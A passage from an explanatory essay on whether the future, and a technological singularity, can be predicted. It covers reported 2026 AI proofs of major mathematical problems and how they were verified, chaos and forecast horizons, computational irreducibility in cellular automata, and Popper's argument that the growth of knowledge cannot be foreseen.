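The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Another is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that they can, because a smooth flow can develop a singularity, in the mathematical sense, after a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof covers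 a fluid that a smooth outside force sets in motion, which is enough to settle the prize question as the institute worded it. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once, for about 88 hours in all.

OpenAI had tried its model on all six remaining prize problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The model solved one of them, and Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

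A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the company's model Claude toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. The night before, someone at a dinner had asked the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the harder form of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that their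 proof relies on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework for much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This is half of another prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory allows no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that he guesses a solution to that half is "pretty far off" (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

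On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts on about 400 problems, a figure that TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* takes from Wired. Researchers outside the company now have to read through them to find out what they contain.

### New results about the limits of computing

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that every procedure for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's procedure is subexponential: its running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ, 1.1ⁿ or any other exponential. It is still not polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out, so it leaves P versus NP open. The disproofs seem to have no practical effect for now. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*,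 reports that Anthropic's procedure beats brute force only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The news in late November was the opposite. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, much as P and NP seem to be. His conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both are sums of the same products, but in the determinant half of them carry a minus sign. A 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion products. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, and Valiant thought none exists for the permanent.

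On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that he was right. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in Anthropic's version, any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. This equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). Because that exponent grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, although it grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

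A day later OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied, one of the most common operations in computing. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and computer scientists have known since the late 1960s that faster methods exist. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, explains that OpenAI had published a method in October that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and now claimed a proof that no method has a smaller exponent. He found the proof of a limit more shocking than the exact number.

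If these results hold up, machines have solved open problems by showing that certain shortcuts don't exist. Solving an open problem can add to the list of tasks that no computer will ever do quickly. Step 2 leaves out this possibility because it groups unsolved problems with intractable ones, as a single category that shrinks as computers improve.

### How much of this has anyone checked?

Most of the confidence in these proofs comes from Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about, so people have to compare the two. The table gives the latest status reported up to December 2026. Besides the sources above, it draws on NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does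 not add up* (2026), *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

| Claim | Computer check | Human check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Passed, but the Lean proof and the written proof differ | Mathematicians believe the result is correct | NPR; Hindustan Times |
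| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI's proof passed | Experts had given no verdict by 7 November | Enter.co; *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Passed | Five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November | Mint |
| Riemann hypothesis | Passed | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof on 21 November; no journal has published a full account | International Business Times |
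| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Incomplete | No outsider had reported a check by late November | Hindustan Times |
| VP and VNP differ | Anthropic's proof passed | None, according to Anthropic | NDTV |

The Riemann proof has the strongest backing. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the first Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

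Human understanding lags far behind these results. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and the physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result don't claim to understand the full written argument. This may not matter for step 2, since a problem can have a solution that nobody understands, but it matters more to someone who hopes to use the solution for something else.

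### Who chooses the problems?

These successes are strong evidence that machines can solve open problems that defeated people for generations. Myhrvold's confidence that mathematicians would always have hard problems to themselves looks misplaced. But all the successes are in areas where the question can be stated exactly and software can check the answer. An AI system can try thousands of bad arguments and discard them quickly. Testing a new drug or a new way of running schools is slower, and the people involved may disagree about what would count as success.

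People also chose which problems the machines would work on. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI took up the six prize problems after rumours that someone had already solved two of them, and that the Navier–Stokes work alone cost millions of dollars in computing. Few problems are famous and also have a rival company working on them. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's panel of mathematical advisers has recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select problems. Without a list of failed attempts, nobody can say what share of open problems the systems can solve.

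The Yang–Mills proof shows that when a problem is solved can depend on how many people work on it. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with ten Balabans the work would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed open for three decades mainly because too few people worked on it. Computing power eventually made up for the shortage, but a few more mathematicians could have done the same.

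Someone who solves a problem can also keep the solution secret. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in a podcast that the company has unpublished breakthroughs. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back results relevant to cryptography, based on what several sources he trusts have told him. No company has publicly shown that its AI can break the encryption in common use. If one of them has a method, its managers and perhaps a government will decide whether to publish it, keep it secret or use it.

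## Computable processes that cannot be predicted

Even if everything that matters follows rules a computer could carry out, as step 1 of the argument claims, it doesn't follow that someone can know the outcome now, as step 4 claims. Some computable processes magnify tiny errors in the data until a forecast is worthless. Some can run forever in ways that no procedure can foresee, even from perfect data. Others may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step. These limits apply to both people and machines, but they are narrower than some critics of the singularity suppose.

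### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, shows how little extra precision can buy with a rule that fits on one line. Take a number, square it, subtract 1.9, and do the same to the result:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ² − 1.9

Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22. The numbers keep jumping between −1.9 and 1.71 and never settle into a repeating pattern. The process is deterministic and computable, so anyone who knows the starting number exactly and carries enough digits can work out the thousandth value.

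Suppose x is an object's position in metres, measured to within one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. If the true position is x and the measured one is x + e, their values at the next step differ by 2xe + e². The e² term is too small to matter, so each step multiplies the error by about 2x. The error grows only when x is more than a half away from zero.

| Step | Position | Size of the error |
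|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | −1.65 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.8225 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | −1.2235 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | −0.4031 | 13.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | −1.7375 | 10.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 1.1190 | 37.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

After six steps the error is 37 times its original size but still far too small to notice. Guinn found that the forecast was wrong by more than 50 percent after 49 steps. When he made the measurement a million times more precise, the forecast lasted 74 steps, a gain of about four steps for each extra decimal place.

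The same relation holds for chaotic processes in general. Let δ be the error at the start and Δ the largest error that the forecaster can accept. The forecast horizon T is roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small errors grow. Guinn's two horizons imply that λ is about 0.55 per step, which means that an average step multiplies the error by 1.74. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, use 1/λ alone as a rough measure of how long two neighbouring paths stay together. Here that is 1.8 steps, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The logarithm then says how many such periods a forecaster has. If measurements became twice as precise every year, in the manner of Kurzweil's curves, the horizon would grow by only one and a quarter steps a year.

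Guinn takes the finest possible measurement to be the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. An instrument that precise would allow predictions about 154 steps ahead, 3.14 times as far as the first instrument allowed. He repeated the test with three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Improving the precision from the width of an atom to 10⁻³⁵ metres extended the prediction horizon from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds.

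In these examples the calculation is easy, and the obstacle is the measurement. A program that keeps 16 decimals will also lose track of the true values after about 74 steps, even if the start is exactly 0.5, because it rounds. The programmer can fix that by keeping more digits, but nobody can add digits to a measurement after it is made. Guinn's forecaster also knows the rule perfectly, while real forecasters, as Sornette and Osorio stress, have at best an approximate model. If the constant were really 1.9000000001 instead of 1.9, the forecast would fail about as early as it does with the imperfect measurement.

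The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described this kind of sensitivity in 1873. In an essay that Transpolitica quotes, he wrote of "singular points" at which an influence too small for anyone to take into account has enormous results, and he thought prediction became impossible there. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell's singular points are exceptional, like a ridge between two valleys, and prediction is still possible on the ordinary slopes. A chaotic process is harder to predict because it repeatedly passes through states that magnify errors.

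### Why weather forecasts may stop at two weeks

According to the logarithmic formula, the prediction horizon keeps growing as long as measurements keep improving, but weather may have a stricter limit. Guinn, citing two studies from 2019, says that local weather can't be forecast more than 15 or 16 days ahead, however plentiful and precise the data.

One of them, by Brisch and Kantz, proposes a mechanism for such a cap. In the simple rule above, all small errors grow at the same average rate. In the atmosphere, small errors may grow faster than large ones, because a gust changes in seconds and a storm system over days. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes eight days to grow from a tenth of the tolerable size to the full size, four days to grow from a hundredth to a tenth, two days from a thousandth to a hundredth, and so on. Each extra decimal place of accuracy then extends the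 forecast by half as much as the last. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds 16 days.

If the atmosphere works like this, the limit applies to every forecasting method, including models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. A better model could get closer to the limit, but could pass it only if the estimate of how fast errors grow is wrong. That is possible, since the estimate also comes from models.

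Guinn adds that perfect instruments might not help, because quantum events seem to be random and a chaotic process would magnify them like any other disturbance. He thinks this could make accurate forecasts of human affairs impossible "beyond a few minutes, hours or days". That is too sweeping, since train timetables and election dates hold for months. How far ahead someone can forecast depends heavily on what they are forecasting.

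### Questions that perfect data cannot settle

With perfect data, chaos would not prevent prediction in a deterministic world, but some questions about the future would still be unanswerable. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that quite simple moving systems can imitate a computer, which turns the halting problem into a question about where the system goes. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) also distinguishes chaos, where the forecaster lacks information about the start, from systems that can compute, where some future states are unpredictable even from a complete description.

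Motion can imitate a computer by storing the tape of Turing's machine in the digits of two numbers, x and y. The digits of y stand for the symbol the machine is reading and everything to the right of it, and the digits of x stand for everything to the left, nearest symbol first. Suppose x = 0.11 and y = 0.101, and the machine's rules require it to replace the 1 it is reading with a 0 and move right. Then y loses its first digit and becomes 10 × 0.101 − 1 = 0.01, while x gains a 0 at the front and becomes (0 + 0.11)/10 = 0.011.

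The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square, and each step of the machine stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other. With a separate square for each of the machine's internal states, a point moving among the squares can perform any computation. If one square represents the stopped state, the point reaches it if and only if the program stops. No procedure can determine for every starting point whether this will happen, even though the starting point is known exactly and each step is simple arithmetic.

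This result has limits as an argument against singularity forecasts. Only questions about what will *ever* or *never* happen are undecidable, and most singularity forecasts name a date. A person can find out where the point will be after a million hops by calculating a million hops. The construction also needs infinitely many exact digits. Each stretch multiplies an error in y by ten, so in a real object heat and vibration would corrupt the stored program within a few dozen moves. Finally, a computer with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, so its long-run behaviour is decidable in principle, though with n bits of memory it could take about 2ⁿ steps to find out.

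### Processes with no shortcut

In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, suggested that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their results substantially faster than by running them. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate an eclipse a thousand years ahead without tracing every second of the moon's motion. Computational irreducibility would also affect forecasts that give a date.

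Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the cell's new colour for each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Some of these rules have shortcuts. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 158 produces the rows 111, 11101, 1110011 and 111011101, where 1 is a black cell and 0 is a white one. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a simple pattern for every row. The millionth row, for example, is 1110 written 500,000 times with a 1 at the end. Simulating a million rows takes about a trillion cell updates, but someone who knows the pattern can write out the two million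 digits of the last row directly.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when both of the others are white. This produces 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the rows soon look random. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, report that nobody knows how to find the colour of any chosen cell without running the system. They add that Wolfram doesn't seem to decide whether no such shortcut exists or people haven't found one yet. A forecaster has no shortcut today in either case, but that limit is permanent only if none exists.

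Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. For any single row there is a fast program that just prints it, so a useful definition must concern one program that gives the nth row for every n. Zwirn and Delahaye reject the requirement that this program must compute all the earlier rows, because a program could calculate slightly altered rows and correct only the last one. They also reject the simpler requirement that no program may be faster than a simulation, because it does not restrict how the program reaches its result.

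Their own definition allows a program to produce earlier rows in altered form. A rule is irreducible if every program that computes the nth row for every n also produces, in order, data from which each earlier row is easy to recover. "Easy" means that one fixed procedure recovers a row in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows. Here T(n) is the time the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n, so T(n)/n is its average time per row.

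From this they prove, consistent with Wolfram's idea, that no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible rule can be modified to recover each row as it runs. Each of the n recoveries takes a negligible fraction of T(n)/n, so together they take a negligible fraction of T(n). The modified program is a step-by-step simulation, so it can't be faster than the best simulation. Because the recoveries add so little time, the original program must take at least about as long as the best simulation.

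Zwirn and Delahaye could not prove that any particular process fits the definition. They left this as an open problem, with candidates including rule 30, rule 110, the sequence of prime numbers and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. Physicists sometimes write as if the matter were settled. For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call rule 110 a proven case because it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. The disagreement comes from different definitions. Universality concerns all starting rows, but Zwirn and Delahaye look at the run that begins with one black cell, which could have a shortcut even if no shortcut works for every start.

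Sornette and Osorio go further, writing that the data from most dynamical systems "have been proved to be computationally irreducible". The theorems they have in mind show that most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves. But those theorems are about the length of a description, while irreducibility is about the time a computation takes. The phrase "the millionth row of rule 30" is a very short description of that row, yet working the row out may still take a trillion updates.

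Even a process proven irreducible could be forecast by simulating it on a faster computer, because irreducibility concerns the number of steps and a faster computer takes the same steps in less time. Someone with complete data on the process and a machine a thousand times faster than it could compute the result in advance. This is feasible for a row of cells. Forecasting a whole economy this way would require simulating every relevant event in it, which is a far greater obstacle than the lack of a formula.

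### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Most people who want a forecast don't need to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked what happens to the 256 rules when an observer ignores detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single new cell, and looked for a rule that the new cells obey. Such a rule is acceptable only if running the original automaton and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying the first row and then running the new rule.

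The cellular automaton Rule 146 turns a cell black if the cell and its two neighbours are all black, or if only the left or only the right neighbour is black. The result looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the details. The pattern is easier to predict if we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only when all three of its cells are black. Three adjacent cells can all turn black only if they and the cell on either side of them were all black at the previous step. Solid black stretches of three or more cells therefore never form or grow, and they lose one cell at each end at every step.

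The blocks consequently follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This rule is trivial to forecast. For instance, a solid stretch of 1,001 black cells shrinks to three after 499 steps, whatever the random-looking cells around it do. The simplified rule makes this forecast possible by leaving out the behaviour of those other cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some simplification of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. They don't know whether there is a deep reason they found no simplification for these rules or whether a bigger computer would have found one. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a simplified description approaches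 certainty as the blocks get larger. They conclude that even a system with undecidable details can be decidable when the observer asks coarser questions.

Automata are less predictable than the figure of 240 suggests. A simplification counts as a success even if the simplified rule is itself complex, and some of the simple rules carry almost no information. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld used the fact that the pattern 01010 can occur in the first row but never afterwards. Blocks that mark only this pattern all turn white after one step and stay white. This correctly predicts the behavior of a universal computer, but they admit that the prediction is trivial. Zenil and colleagues object that this approach reveals little about rule 30, and that nobody has a general way to tell when large-scale prediction will work.

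Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every possible way of simplifying a block and kept whichever ones worked, whereas a forecaster usually starts with a question, and the quantity it concerns may not follow a simple rule. Sometimes it does, as in Sornette and Osorio's example of the air in an office. Each of about 10²⁵ molecules moves chaotically and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure of the air still follows from its volume, temperature and quantity by the ideal gas law. Automata and gases can't settle whether technology as a whole averages out in this way, so answering that requires evidence about technology.

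### Would a superintelligence be barely smarter than a person?

Guinn thinks chaos undermines the idea of superintelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future, anticipate the effects of one's actions and choose actions that serve one's goals. Even if computing power grows exponentially, the forecast horizon grows only linearly. He infers that the abilities of superintelligent machines "may only be minimally, if at all, greater than current human capabilities".

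This inference is weak, because an agent that can look again and correct its course rarely has to forecast far ahead. Guinn's own rule, for example, has a resting point near −0.966, where squaring the number and subtracting 1.9 gives the same number back. The point is unstable, so an object that starts a thousandth of a metre away will be far from it after about ten steps. But an agent that can measure the object's position to within a thousandth of a metre at every step, and give it a small push each time, can keep it near the resting point.

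Near the resting point, each step multiplies a deviation by −1.93. A push of 1.93 times the measured deviation cancels it, but measurement error leaves a deviation of about two millimetres, which the next push corrects. The agent can hold the object in place indefinitely with pushes of less than six millimetres, although it could not forecast the object's undisturbed motion more than about a dozen steps ahead. Physicists call this technique the control of chaos. A ship's pilot does something similar when steering through unpredictable gusts.

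Steering works only if the agent can observe the process often, act on it quickly and undo its mistakes. These abilities don't help once Maxwell's spark has set the forest on fire. But where these conditions hold, a machine could have a large advantage over a person by measuring more often and reacting faster, even if it can't predict any further ahead.

Guinn's second argument concerns the rapid branching of possible futures, and he tested it with the chess program Stockfish. He had the program play itself to produce 100 different positions, then had it search repeatedly from each one, doubling the number of positions it examined each time. He compared its choices with the three best moves it found after examining about 17 billion positions, which took around four hours. Agreement rose quickly and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to choose one of the best moves after searching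 8 million positions as after searching a billion. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed its choice only about 5 percent of the time.

The experiment shows diminishing returns to search for this program. It can't show that the program's play is close to the best possible, because the standard of comparison is Stockfish's own choice. A program that misjudged a position in the same way at every depth would get a perfect score. Guinn reports that AlphaZero, a chess program based on neural networks, decisively beat Stockfish in a match, so play much stronger than Stockfish's plateau was possible. He replies that individual neural networks plateau too. That is true of any one network, but engineers can replace a network that has stopped improving.

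Guinn also concedes that small advantages matter. He estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games. He accepts that machines only slightly better than people could take over trading and many jobs, but he doubts they could outsmart humanity, because people could use other machines as tools against them. That may be true, but the argument does not depend on chaos.

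Guinn's definition of intelligence is also too narrow to support his conclusion. The proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 did not depend on forecasting anything chaotic, and neither does much of engineering. Engineers generally avoid chaos by building things that behave predictably. Guinn's calculation is a good reason to doubt that any mind could foresee the details of a chaotic world, but it doesn't measure how much a mind could do without foreseeing them.

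### Does unpredictability make human-level AI impossible?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw an even stronger conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it, their argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system, in a sense that includes turbulent fluids and most other processes in nature.
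2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, for mathematical reasons.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is a singularity.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, attacks the third premise by separating two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that no method known today can model a complex system, or that no possible method can. The conclusion needs the second meaning, which Landgrebe and Smith claim, and they compare their result to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. But they offer no such proof. Their evidence is that known methods fail, that success would require a greater mathematical advance than the calculus, and that eminent physicists have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport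 answers that people before the calculus could not have imagined it either.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they write that any approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a claim about running time and answers that people can solve some cases even of hard computational problems. This reply is less successful than his others, because the passage reads more naturally as a claim about chaos, where the difficulty is the exponential growth of errors rather than running time.

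Read that way, it has a better answer, which Rapaport gives elsewhere in his essay. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to get within it. A simulated brain that drifted away from the original within a second would be useless for predicting what that person will say, but it might still think as well as the original. Similarly, two runs of Guinn's rule that start an atom's width apart soon differ in every value, yet both are still valid examples of the rule.

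The second premise is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, in which a machine produces the same outputs in its own way, from emulation, in which it follows the same internal steps. He says most AI researchers want only simulation. He also points out that a model must leave things out to be useful. People drive and hold conversations with very incomplete models of the world, and they make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of mathematical proof from a self-driving car, whereas Rapaport would ask whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

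Landgrebe and Smith's argument also rules out too much. They count steam engines and computers among the systems that nobody can model exactly. Yet engineers build both, as Rapaport observes, so exact prediction cannot be a condition for building something.

None of this shows that human-level AI is possible, and Rapaport claims only that nobody has proved it impossible. But one of the more specific claims in Landgrebe and Smith's book already looks wrong. They argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. By 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT could arguably respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its engineers had built it without an exact model of language or its users.

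## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

Chaos and irreducibility limit forecasts of physical processes, even those that involve no learning. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that learning adds another limit, because people will act on discoveries that nobody has made yet. If he was right, step 4 of the argument from computability is false, because nobody can know the outcome now, however regular the laws of nature are. His argument is not the logical proof he thought it was, but a weaker version holds. It gives more reason to doubt Kurzweil's description of life after 2045 than his claim that machines will match human intelligence.

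### Popper's argument against historicism

Popper criticized historicism, the view that history follows laws that people can use to predict its future. Z. A. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Soviet philosopher Abram Deborin, for example, credited Marx with an "absolutely new science" that could foresee historical development. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is also a form of historicism, with technology in place of class struggle.

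By 1935 Popper had worked out his main objections, but he later admitted that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his steps, of which the first three carry the weight:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
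2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that no theory of history can do for societies what theoretical physics does for the planets, and that historicism collapses.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply until mass starvation became inevitable. Malthus used the best science of his day, but he couldn't allow for what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

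Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, so most of the debate has been about premise 2. Popper's short argument for it, which he found convincing but did not consider a proof, was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." He also gave a longer, formal argument, first published in 1950, that no predictor can predict all of its own future results. The two arguments have different weaknesses.

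### Can anyone predict a discovery without making it?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the short argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, with some difficulty, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

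David Gordon thinks the short argument is a trick of definition, as he writes in *Popper and the Course of History* in Mises Wire. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows any of it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam will contain any questions the class can't answer.

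Popper could reply that his argument starts from a conditional premise, that if knowledge grows, there are things people will know only later. This is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend on a fact about the world, namely that people will keep making important discoveries. Gordon says he would bet that they will, and objects only to the claim that logic can establish it. His objection does little to help I. J. Good and Kurzweil, since their forecasts assume that discoveries will come faster than ever.

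Gordon also argues, more damagingly for premise 2, that Popper's definition doesn't prevent anyone from correctly predicting what people will come to accept. A successful prediction wouldn't count as "future knowledge", since that term covers only what nobody knows now. For example, most mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. If the proof announced in November 2026 stands, they were right about what their successors would know, even though none of them could have written the proof. But relying on such expectations is risky. Many computer scientists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption, and in October 2026 two companies announced that it was false.

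Another objection, which Gordon reports but doesn't use, is that people can foresee an invention in outline. At the start of the twentieth century some people predicted television without any idea how to build a set. They needed only to think of its purpose, seeing distant events as they happen, which everyone already understood. The wheel is a special case because a good description of a wheel is nearly a set of instructions for making one. MacIntyre recognised this limit and applied his conclusion to inventions that depend on a radically new concept.

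So the short argument is strongest against predictions of ideas nobody has words for yet, and much weaker against predictions that someone will find a way to do something people already want.

### The machine that does the opposite

Popper's formal argument is about predictors that try to foresee their own results. To see the difficulty, suppose an engineer builds a box with a green lamp and a red lamp. At noon a forecaster must feed it a card naming the lamp that will light. One minute later the box lights the other lamp, so the forecast is always wrong.

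The forecaster will be wrong even if she knows every wire in the box and has unlimited computing power. If she feeds in GREEN, the red lamp lights, and if she switches to RED, the green lamp lights. Let P be her prediction and A what the box does, each with the value 0 or 1. The box makes A = 1 − P, but a correct prediction needs A = P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies both equations.

Nothing in this setup is random or freely chosen. A bystander who knows that the forecaster always starts with GREEN can write "red" on a piece of paper, keep it in his pocket and be right every time. The forecaster can't predict the box even if she knows exactly the same facts as the bystander, because her prediction is one of the causes of what she is predicting.

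People can behave like the box. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver learns from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and he may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Scriven then shows that the problem can arise even if the forecaster reveals nothing. Suppose a person wants to falsify any prediction about her choice, knows everything the forecaster knows, and can do the same calculations in time. If the information implied that she would choose one option, she would work this out and choose another. So the forecaster can't rationally infer her choice from that information. The result is strong, but its conditions are demanding, because few people know everything that a forecaster knows about them, and even fewer would give up what they want just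 to prove someone wrong.

A computer can't always predict its own output, for much the same reason that the program HALTS can't exist. If it calculates in the morning what it will print at noon, and its program then makes it print the opposite, its forecast must fail. Popper made a more technical argument in 1950. As Takacs notes, he started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of mathematical rules above a certain strength leaves some statements undecided. The difficulty with this argument is that a computer could refuse to consider those statements, and anyone could predict the refusal.

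Popper also argued, more simply, that a predictor trying to work out its own future result tends to reach the answer only when the result arrives, too late for a prediction. Irreducibility alone does not rule out prediction, because someone can forecast an irreducible process by simulating it on a faster computer, but a computer predicting itself cannot be faster than itself. If a piece of research has no shortcut, and every researcher and machine is already working at full speed, nobody can get the answer early. The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Popper's later book on determinism, *The Open Universe*, in the London Review of Books. Though he disagreed with Popper about much else, he accepted as reasonable the claim that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

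Popper needed a conclusion about societies for premise 2. He held that his proof covers any group of predictors that exchange information, so no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. But the proof rules out only a predictor that foresees *all* its results. A computer programmed to print zero every day can predict itself perfectly, and a society can safely predict that its textbooks will still contain Pythagoras's theorem in fifty years. The proof shows that every predictor has blind spots, but it doesn't show where they are. They might include the discoveries that will transform the economy, or only contrived cases like the box. Scientists don't usually try to falsify forecasts of what they will discover.

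### Which forecasts survive

Popper thought his argument was compatible with social science. He wrote that it applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. An essay from the Mises Institute contrasts scientific predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B, with the historicist's claim that A will happen.

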